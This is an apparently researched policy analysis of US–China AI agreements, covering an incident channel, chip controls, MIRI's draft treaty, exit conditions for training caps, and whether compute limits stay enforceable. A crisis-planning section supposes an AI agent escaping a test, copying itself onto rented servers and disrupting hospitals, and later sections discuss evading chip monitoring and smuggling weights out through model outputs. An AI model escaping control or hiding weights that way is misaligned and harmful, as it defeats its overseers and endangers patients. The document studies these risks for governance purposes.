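| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Written | Written |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Written | Written |
| November 2026 | No major military operation without human involvement | Bessent's interview | General statement on human control of AI |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks | General call for coordination on AI safety |

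It is unclear whether the dialogue round due by November took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th, again within the trade mechanism. On 24 November Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described it as due that month. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened. Officials may have met quietly, counted their discussions in Shenzhen as the round, or postponed it. The Board of Trade's farm group, by contrast, met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Commerce Ministry publicised the talks the next day.

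### Chip controls

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore tightening the restrictions while he prepared to discuss AI safety with China.

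The meeting went ahead anyway, and China's account of it did not mention chips. This supports the case for a narrow deal, at least one limited to talks. A limit on training would be much harder to separate from the dispute over chips. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask why they should accept a cap on computing power from a country already trying to deny them that power. If they agreed, the United States might gain the cap and still keep its chip controls.

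The controls could also make an agreement harder to verify. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence because it is trying to build its own supply. Inspectors who rely on American companies' sales records would miss Chinese-made chips. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind, which would give negotiators some time before these untracked chips became a serious problem.

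Washington could instead offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections. But if China then expelled the inspectors, which it could do in a day, the United States could not take back the chips it had already delivered. For the exchange to work, the United States would probably have to deliver chips in small batches as inspections continued, or supply computing power remotely so that the seller could cut it off.

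### Trading AI for something else

Such an exchange is an example of issue linkage, which makes agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. Linkage can make a deal acceptable to a side that would otherwise reject it. Suppose that AI inspections give the United States a gain of 5 but China a loss of 3, because they reveal secrets. If easing trade restrictions gives China a gain of 4 and the United States a loss of 2, both countries gain from combining the two.

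| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI inspections alone | +5 | −3 |
| Easier trade alone | −2 | +4 |
| Both together | +3 | +1 |

China would refuse the first deal alone and the United States would refuse the second, but both would gain from the two together. Bessent and He have made this kind of trade before, though not over AI. In October 2025 they agreed in Kuala Lumpur on a framework under which Washington would drop a threatened 100 per cent tariff and Beijing would delay export controls on rare earths, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast.

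Linkage also gives each agreement more ways to fail. If an AI deal had a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year by itself and a trade truce had a 70 per cent chance, a package that needed both would have a 63 per cent chance, assuming the risks were independent. Either government could also threaten to suspend AI cooperation to gain leverage in a dispute over soybeans. In 1974 the US Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union conditional on freer emigration, mainly for Soviet Jews. Moscow rejected the terms in January 1975 and abandoned the 1972 trade agreement, and Congress had to wait some years for the emigration it wanted.

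The AI dialogue is already exposed to this danger because the chief trade negotiators also run it. This helps in some ways, since Bessent and He meet often and can reach their presidents. But the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. Headlines in Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* mention Trump's new threat of tariffs of up to 20 per cent on China and thirteen other economies, which Beijing called a political manoeuvre. If the truce collapses, the same officials will be responsible for both retaliation and the AI dialogue.

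The G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December is the last scheduled chance for the presidents to settle this in person before the truce expires. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trump was less definite on 4 December, when he said he expected China to be represented in some way, according to the Greek news site MyPortal.

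The naval agreement is a possible model for using linkage without depending on it. Presidents could approve an AI channel as part of a larger bargain, then hand it to technical staff with their own budget and a fixed schedule. Triolo expects such a channel to need dedicated staff in any case. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Straits Times that summits in general become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents don't have to intervene in every dispute.

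### How much détente each agreement needs

The ratings below are judgements based mainly on the cases above. They assume that the two governments remain competitors and keep their current leaders.

| Agreement | Relations it needs | Probable effect of a Taiwan crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Regular contact between officials, even if relations are hostile | Beijing suspends it or stops answering |
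| Duty to notify | Some confidence that the other side won't exploit a report | Each side reports only what its rival has already noticed |
| Red line | Almost any for an unverified promise, a lasting thaw for a verified one | The promise stands, but commanders have more reason to break it |
| Testing rules | A limited thaw to share methods, much more trust to share models | Exchanges stop |
| Limits on training | Détente over AI and chips that both expect to outlast their current leaders | Negotiations end, perhaps for years |

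The narrow-deal view therefore seems right about the incident channel and probably about a basic duty to notify. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects the channel to focus on incidents that do grave damage, such as an AI system mistakenly attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. Neither side has much reason to hide such an event once the other has seen it. Better relations matter more when a report reveals something the rival did not know, and most when inspectors have to enter data centres.

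Chinese advisers appear to make a similar distinction. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that several of them rejected a new appeal for caution from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, put development first and wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. They don't speak for Xi, but their remarks suggest that Beijing could accept a duty to notify well before it accepted a slowdown.

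A crisis over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, would test even the least demanding of these agreements. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues, including the naval safety meetings, and suspended climate talks. The climate talks resumed within about three months, but high-level military contacts took more than a year to recover. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks, which had begun only the previous November, because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Since China halted these talks over a visit and arms sales, a blockade would presumably stop far more.

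A crisis over Taiwan would also make AI more dangerous. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, so both governments would fear for their supply, and both armed forces would want to use whatever systems they had. If an AI agent then accidentally broke into a power company's network, officials would have good reason to suspect an attack. The incident channel would be most valuable in those hours, yet China has tended to cut contacts at such moments to show its anger. Negotiators could reduce the risk of a cutoff by writing into the agreement that neither side may suspend the channel during a dispute, and by having duty officers send test messages every day, as their American and Soviet counterparts did on the hotline.

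## Drafting agreements before a crisis

A rule that neither side may suspend the incident channel is useful only if it is in the agreement before a dispute begins. The same is true of most provisions an AI agreement would need. Alarm after a shock seldom lasts more than a few months, so negotiators build on existing texts. They did this with the IAEA's guidelines after Chernobyl and with the Vienna Convention after the discovery of the ozone hole.

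Wilkinson and colleagues give the later example of hydrofluorocarbons, the gases that replaced CFCs. The United States had led the drafting of limits on these gases years before enough governments supported them. Once enough did, in 2016, the members of the Montreal Protocol could adopt the limits fairly quickly as the Kigali Amendment. No disaster prompted the change in support, so a draft can also be useful when politics shifts for ordinary reasons.

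### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed draft agreement on AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people went on using existing AI. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the halt.

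Any state could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council on which each had a veto. A technical body under the council would track chips and supervise training. The rules for a training run would depend on how much computation it used. The last column below shows how long the run would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
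|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 2 years |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 73 days |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the cap, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the cap.

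The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, because a prohibited run would take that many chips two years at half their top speed, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster on their territory, move it to a facility open to inspection and register it. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s, but expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

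Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running it. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off. The technical body would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Taiwan could accept inspections without becoming a party to the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

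A cap on training would weaken if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. The draft therefore prohibits or supervises research into faster AI chips, better general-purpose training and training across scattered chips, but allows work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. The nearest American precedent is the "born secret" rule, which restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone creates it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates freedom of speech.

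Enforcement is the weakest part of the draft. A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the council acts only by consensus, so Washington or Beijing could block an inspection of its own sites. The other government would have to rely on its intelligence services and on what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which range up to cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities. Parties would promise in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. Neither government seems likely to accept that for strikes on its own territory.

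Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist and that their numbers are best guesses. They outline a gradual route, starting with a joint promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs would come next, followed later by negotiations on the full limits. The two governments have begun to build a communication channel but have not made the promise about cyberattacks.

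The draft's fifteen articles also include no general duty to report an AI accident, although that is probably the first obligation governments would accept after one.

### How the limits would end

A government asked to hold back will want to know for how long. The MIRI draft has no end date, and its limits would stay until Washington and Beijing both agreed to relax them. Finke (2026) looks for a better answer in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July workshop paper that assumes China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computing power used in training. Meeting a "relaxation condition" would raise the cap, and meeting a "termination condition" would end the agreement. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed specified what achievement would end it. They mainly covered how a dissatisfied party could leave.

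Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, which means that meeting the condition shows the danger has fallen, even if companies try to manipulate the result. Sovereignty comes second and means that a state can still withdraw if its view of the risk changes. Verifiability, the third, means that everyone can tell when the condition has been met. Precedent comes last and means that similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

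| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and preparedness advance far enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

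A fixed end date for the limits is easy to check, but companies could spend the final year preparing to race. A period without incidents would be weak evidence of what would happen once the limits were gone, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. Progress in safety is the most accurate condition but is hard to define. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

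Nobody can yet write a satisfactory condition, so Finke would give a new organisation five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. A state could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

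The two proposals differ most in what happens when governments disagree. A government that wanted to race could let the five-year plan's limits lapse by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing an extension. Under the MIRI draft, any government that wanted to keep the limits could veto changes to them, and a rival could leave only after giving a year's notice and giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The US Congress would probably find the five-year plan easier to approve, but that plan would give each side more reason to prepare for the limits to end.

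### What Chatham House would have ready

Neither paper gives officials much to use in the first weeks of a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, recommend modular treaties to fill this gap. Governments would agree on the core in advance, including the scope, main obligations and how to handle compliance. They would then add parts to suit the crisis, since an attack on hospitals would call for different rules from a pathogen designed with AI.

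Diplomats could agree on wording without signing anything, which would let them postpone arguments about enforcement and sovereignty. But postponing the hardest question can delay everything else, as it has with the WHO Pandemic Agreement.

Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to agree beforehand on red lines that would trigger set procedures. If someone used AI to design a biological weapon, for example, a procedure for reporting the threat would start at once. International organisations could write some of these procedures without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board already has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis, and it could extend them to market shocks caused by AI.

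National AI safety institutes now mostly test models and do research. Chatham House proposes giving them formal duties in a crisis and having allied countries' institutes form joint response teams. These teams could establish facts quickly, but China might not believe their findings because it does not belong to the institutes' international network. Back-channels between officials and between technical experts would therefore matter more for relations with China. They would let each side ask awkward questions without defending the answers in public.

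The last recommendation is to prepare explanations. Officials and scientists would rehearse how to present an incident as a shared threat, and governments would arrange joint investigations so they could publish the same account. Rehearsal could help prevent a repeat of the quarrel over the origin of COVID-19. It could also tempt officials to announce a shared danger before they know whether the incident was an accident or an attack.

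### From the first 72 hours to month six

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company in 2027. It copies itself onto rented servers in several countries and disrupts hospital computers in Ohio and Guangdong. Patients die in both places. The timeline below assumes that the incident channel is working and that diplomats have drafted modules in advance.

| Time | Who acts | What they try to produce | Where it could stall |
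|---|---|---|---|
| First 72 hours | The developer, both countries' cyber agencies and the channel's duty officers | Containment, preserved records and a message that this was not an attack | The company does not recognise its own agent, or Beijing does not believe the message |
| Days 4–14 | Technical teams from both countries, with scientists from a third | A short joint account of the facts | Washington classifies the records, or politicians start assigning blame |
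| Weeks 3–6 | The chief US and Chinese AI negotiators, then a neutral host | A date and a mandate for talks | They argue over who attends or bring in tariffs |
| Months 2–3 | Government lawyers and technical officials | A binding duty to notify | They cannot agree on military systems or on who decides what is serious |
| Months 4–5 | The same officials, with AI developers | Common tests for containing agents | Companies and security agencies refuse access to models |
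| Month 6 | The two presidents | Signature of the duty to notify, and a deadline for the testing rules | Attention has moved on, or a new dispute has begun |

The developer would have the best evidence but might be slow to find it, as OpenAI was after the Medicare intrusion. China would also want to check an American company's story for itself. The US government could send it server addresses, times and samples of the agent's code without handing over the model's weights. Chinese engineers could then compare this evidence with their own records.

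AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, whose board took 25 days after the Chernobyl explosion to call a meeting of experts. The officials who run the US–China AI dialogue could meet sooner, but they also negotiate trade. A country such as Singapore or Switzerland could host talks among more countries.

A duty to notify is the best module to offer first. The US president could accept it through an executive agreement, it would reveal less than inspections, and the incident would have just shown why both sides need it. Negotiators could start from the American agencies' definition of a control incident, borrow MIRI's deadlines of 36 hours and five days, and add a power to follow up unofficial reports, like the WHO's.

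Starting with a cap on training would probably waste the political window. Congress would have to approve the cap, and even if it took effect in month six, governments would have until month ten to locate their chips. But an easy first agreement could let leaders claim they had solved the problem. Writing the deadline for rules on testing into the notification agreement would make it harder for them to stop there.

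Six months is optimistic even for agreeing on a duty to notify. Of the earlier shocks, only Chernobyl led to binding agreements that quickly, and the Soviet Union, which was responsible for the accident, supported them.

### Outdated drafts and absent governments

AI changes so fast that a draft may be obsolete by the time governments need it. The MIRI paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability level falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, a developer could match a 10²⁴ FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could then train such a model in 81 days instead of two years.

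Scher and colleagues plan for thresholds going out of date by letting the technical body change them and by moving details into annexes. Other parts of a draft, such as rules on voting, confidentiality and access for inspectors, should last longer. Someone still has to revise the numbers every year, and a change in how developers build AI could undermine the whole approach.

Governments may also ignore a text they did not help to write. The drafts that proved useful in earlier crises, such as the 1962 test-ban text and the IAEA's guidelines, mostly had official backing. MIRI's draft comes from four researchers at an American institute known for its alarm about AI, and that origin is unlikely to appeal to the Chinese government or the Trump administration.

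Drafts written outside government are still an easy way to find problems, such as a council member's power to block inspections of itself. Officials can also borrow a clause from a draft without endorsing the rest. The unofficial talks between Tsinghua University and Brookings could go further and produce a joint text on notification, which either government would find harder to dismiss as the other side's idea.

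### Emergency powers and excluded states

Rules written in fear can be excessive, and temporary ones can become permanent. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Several of its surveillance powers were due to expire in 2005, but in 2006 Congress made most of them permanent. An AI emergency could likewise leave governments with lasting powers to monitor researchers or shut down computer systems.

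Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers to have defined triggers, judicial limits and strict transparency. The MIRI draft includes a stronger safeguard for threshold changes. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Scher and colleagues concede that the monitoring they propose could help authoritarian governments, but argue that letting between one and ten people control a superintelligence would be more dangerous.

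That reply does not cover Protective Actions. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A safer draft would leave out military force and rely on the existing law of self-defence. It would deter cheating less, but governments would be more likely to sign it.

Most countries would have no vote under the MIRI draft. The United States and China could amend the agreement for every party, and countries that stayed out would have trouble buying AI chips. Lower-income countries similarly had little influence over the new financial rules after the 2008 crisis. The usual defense of this arrangement is that two governments can act faster than 190. The draft also allows the council to expand.

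Speed is a good reason to let Washington and Beijing write a duty to notify by themselves, since that duty would mainly bind them, but it is a weaker reason to let them decide what chips or research other countries may have. Some of those countries also have leverage. For example, a chip-tracking system would need the Netherlands' cooperation, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips.

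### Whether preparation becomes an excuse

Planning for a crisis can give a government a respectable reason to postpone talks until one arrives. If people become used to small incidents, the government may never recognise the moment to negotiate. Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach "explicitly second-best" to reaching agreement in advance.

Much of the preparation would be useful even without a disaster. Governments can test the incident channel, compare definitions and try out inspection methods now, and each of these would also make an ordinary negotiation easier. The danger is that governments will set the draft aside until a crisis comes. They could reduce this risk by setting a date for talks as well as a trigger, so that negotiators would meet to discuss the draft in, say, January 2028 even if nothing had gone wrong.

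## Whether the chance of an agreement is shrinking

Setting a date for talks, such as January 2028, would help only if limits on AI could still work by then. Governments have to want limits while limits are still technically possible. Suppose the chance that Washington and Beijing both want limits is 10 per cent now and 30 per cent in five years, while the chance that the limits would work falls from 80 per cent to 20. The chance of a working agreement then falls from 8 per cent to 6, even though the two governments have become more likely to want one.

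Waiting did little to reduce the superpowers' ability to verify a nuclear freeze, because satellites made missile silos easier to count in 1972 than in 1962. With AI, what inspectors need to find may become smaller and easier to copy each year, so delay could make an agreement harder to verify.

### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines whether governments could still impose limits on AI if they came to want them. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty. He assumes limits like those in the draft, including monitoring of large chip clusters and a cap on training. He identifies fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to enforce such limits and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

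| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| **Training thresholds** | More efficient training; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer | Training spread over many small clusters; failure of limits on research | – |
| **Dangerous models** | Developing one; releasing one; releasing AI that runs without people | – | – |
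| **Politics** | – | Public support for AI and dependence on it; geopolitical change | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

On these ratings, willingness can recover after a bad period more easily than feasibility can, because a government can change its mind about inspections in a week but cannot undo the discovery of a better training method.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, if it could substantially help build another model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a copy can run on a few, so inspectors have to watch far more places once a dangerous model exists.

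Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch the two sides destroy their missiles, but the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on one ordinary drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips and in many saved versions. An outsider might have copied the weights before monitoring began, and the developer could have done so more easily.

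The fifteen pathways can also lead to one another. One of them is the development of a dangerous model, and by Barnett's count, eight of the other fourteen could directly lead someone to develop one. Refusal of inspections is among the eight, so a political failure that governments could reverse might cause an irreversible technical one. A dangerous model that can do AI research would make research limits harder to enforce, and the new methods it found would make the next dangerous model cheaper to train.

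His analysis applies mainly to training limits. He says comprehensive monitoring matters less for rules based on legal liability or company reporting, which offer lower assurance. An incident channel or a duty to notify would remain feasible despite nearly everything in the table except a collapse in relations.

### How long a training cap would last

Suppose a dangerous model needs 500 times the compute that an agreement permits. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, the model would need 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If better methods divide the requirement by *g* each year, the model fits under the cap after *t* years, where *gᵗ* = 500 and so *t* = log 500 ÷ log *g*.

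Estimates of *g* vary widely. Ho and colleagues put it at about 3 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), MIRI gets 16 or 60 from newer models, depending on how it averages them, and settles on an overall estimate of 20. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI trends, gives a best guess of 10 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The 80 per cent ranges from MIRI and Epoch AI both start at 2.

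| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Basis | Years until the model fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end for MIRI and Epoch AI | 9.0 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 5.7 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.7 |
| 20 | MIRI's overall view | 2.1 |
| 60 | MIRI's higher result | 1.5 |

Governments could keep lowering the cap on compute, but each cut would prohibit additional harmless work. Barnett thinks such limits would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

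### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates partly measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. MIRI studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included later improvements, such as training a model to reason before it answers.

MIRI also measured catch-up, which is how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls after someone has reached it. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can train a small model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the larger model it was trained on, with about 3 per cent of the training compute.

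The data are poor as well. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so analysts may have to fit a trend through a handful of models. Epoch AI found that error ranges across the literature ran from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the yearly gain ranges from 2 times at one level of ability to almost 30,000 times at another. A critic blamed the high average on two inefficient models, but removing them lowered it only from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic withdrew that objection and made a forecast that implied about 13 times a year. Both sides still accepted that newer models may look better than they are because developers tune them to the tests.

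Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better data, and that some methods save more compute as training runs get bigger. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design. With thirty times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient as the older design.

Both explanations suggest that a cap might slow the progress that undermines it. If nobody could train larger models, developers would have no stronger models to copy from than those that already existed, and they would miss the savings that appear only at larger scales. The 60-times figure is therefore most relevant while the race continues, and a lower figure seems more likely once a cap is in force. This is a reason to set a cap early, since developers could copy from any larger model trained before it.

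### Chips outside the known data centres

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. This concentration is less reassuring because even a fixed share of new chips represents more compute each year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

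Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3 per cent of the world's stock but a third of China's. A tenth of those chips in one hidden facility could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months at the speed the MIRI draft assumes.

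The estimate draws on court cases and journalism. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Trade records offer an independent check. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone undetected. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, says its findings on diverted chips almost certainly understate the total.

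Developers may also learn to train a large model on many small clusters connected by the internet. The MIRI draft would leave a cluster of 16 H100s unmonitored. About 1,000 such clusters, costing roughly $500 million in total at 2025 prices, could together perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year if no computing time were lost to slow connections. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, 100 clusters could achieve the same result.

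Training over real internet connections wastes computing power, but researchers at leading companies keep publishing ways to reduce the loss. Barnett cites a 2026 project that trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a capable state might evade both measures.

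### Open models and automated research

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking ability. If the pattern holds, governments would have about half a year after a dangerous closed model appears before an open equivalent comes out. A duty to notify, the easiest binding agreement to reach after a shock, would take six months even on the optimistic timetable.

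The lag could grow if developers stopped releasing their strongest weights, and governments could forbid such releases without waiting for a treaty. But a single release could defeat these restrictions. If thousands of people downloaded a dangerous model small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster, Barnett thinks it might be effectively impossible to stop them from using it.

Automated research would also weaken the plan's monitoring of researchers. Treaty inspectors could interview the fairly small number of people able to advance frontier AI, and a government would struggle to hire many of them in secret. But AI systems that do this research could be copied, and they would work on chips that the treaty lets owners use to run existing models.

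Barnett counts AI companies' race to automate their own research among the trends that are reducing the chance of an agreement. Nobody knows how soon AI could do this research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median estimates for when AI research would be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033.

It is also unclear whether automated research would speed itself up. In the usual model, progress accelerates without extra chips only if a measure of the returns to research effort is above 1, and published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Epoch AI adds that some improvements may need ever larger training runs, in which case a limit on compute would also slow automated researchers.

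### Reasons to think prospects are improving

Governments take the danger more seriously than they did in 2025, and the United States and China now have an official AI dialogue. The political obstacles Barnett describes may therefore be shrinking while some of the technical ones grow. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, which shows that a refusal need not be permanent.

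Some technical trends also favour restraint. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, so inspectors could start with those five companies. New chips are even easier to track, since TSMC makes most of the advanced processors and three companies make the fast memory they need, according to Epoch AI. Chinese production probably leaves only a small gap in this tracking, as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks memory.

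Researchers are also getting better at checking what chips do. Barnett cites 2025 work on confirming that a computer ran the model its owner declared and on detecting attempts to smuggle weights out through a model's answers. He wants methods like these to withstand attack by a government before anyone relies on them. Without such methods, rivals might insist that owners switch the chips off, which would make an agreement much more expensive.

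The growing concentration of ownership is weaker evidence than it looks, because the amount of computing power outside the largest owners can still grow. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so a 29 per cent share held by others would be almost 6 million. If the total doubles and that share stays the same, inspectors will have twice as much to find outside the largest owners.

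A modest agreement, such as an incident channel or a duty to notify, is probably becoming more likely, because it depends mostly on political will. The outlook for a lasting cap on training is worse. Governments are more likely to consider a cap than they were, but efficiency gains, smuggled chips and open models are making one harder to enforce, and better monitoring has not yet offset their effect.

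### Whether early rules would fix the wrong targets

Waiting could produce better rules, because nobody yet knows what an AI treaty should limit. In October 2023 the Biden administration required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Less than a year later OpenAI released o1, which gained part of its ability from computing longer before answering, and a count of training compute leaves out that extra computation. Scher and colleagues leave open whether FLOP limits are the right tool. If Epoch AI is right that better data explain much of recent progress, a ban on research into algorithms might also fail to stop much of that progress.

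A bad rule can make a better one harder to adopt. The 1963 test ban moved nuclear testing underground, and a cap on AI training might similarly move investment into methods it did not cover. Companies that had adapted to the cap would then have a reason to oppose a better rule.

This is a good argument against writing a permanent number into a treaty in 2026, but a weaker one against keeping a register of large chip clusters, which would be useful for almost any later rule. The objection also depends on a better-designed rule still being enforceable by the time governments agreed on it.

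### Why no one can see a point of no return coming

The date after which a training cap could no longer work depends on quantities that no one can measure in advance. If a dangerous model now needs between 50 and 5,000 times the permitted compute, and efficiency improves 3 to 60 times a year, the model would fit under the cap after somewhere between just under one year and almost eight years.

Better statistics would narrow this range only slowly. Developers do not know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Even then, a benchmark score cannot be converted into a level of risk, and a model may fail a test only because the testers did not find the right way to prompt it. Information about chips also arrives late. The Supermicro charges made public in March 2026 described shipments to China in April and May 2025.

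Governments could also pass the point without any event alerting them. A company might train a model that could automate its research, a spy might copy the model, and everyone else might learn of this only when a second developer caught up unexpectedly. A warning shot might then come too late for a training cap to work.

Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal. Taken too far, this reasoning would justify almost any restriction at any time, since no one can ever show that the danger is still far away. It works best for measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be distant.

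### Cheap measures that keep the option open

Barnett recommends measures that would not halt AI development. The table sets them against the main difficulty with each.

| Measure | What it would preserve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Find existing stocks of AI chips and build location checks into new ones | Knowledge of where the chips are | Rivals may see the checks as surveillance |
| Encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips | A short list of sites to inspect | More power for the largest cloud companies |
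| Restrict exports of chip-making equipment | A short list of factories to watch | Resentment in China |
| Pay for research on chip monitoring | A way to keep using existing AI under a cap | The methods must withstand attack by a government |
| Require developers to report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and protect whistleblowers | Warning before a dangerous model is released | Tests are a poor guide to danger |
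| Exchange data-centre locations and news of AI progress with China | A basis for later verification | Each side reveals some of its strength |

The United States could begin most of these measures without China. Reporting rules and monitoring research look the most worthwhile. They would also help with ordinary accidents and cybercrime, so governments do not need to decide first whether superintelligence is near.

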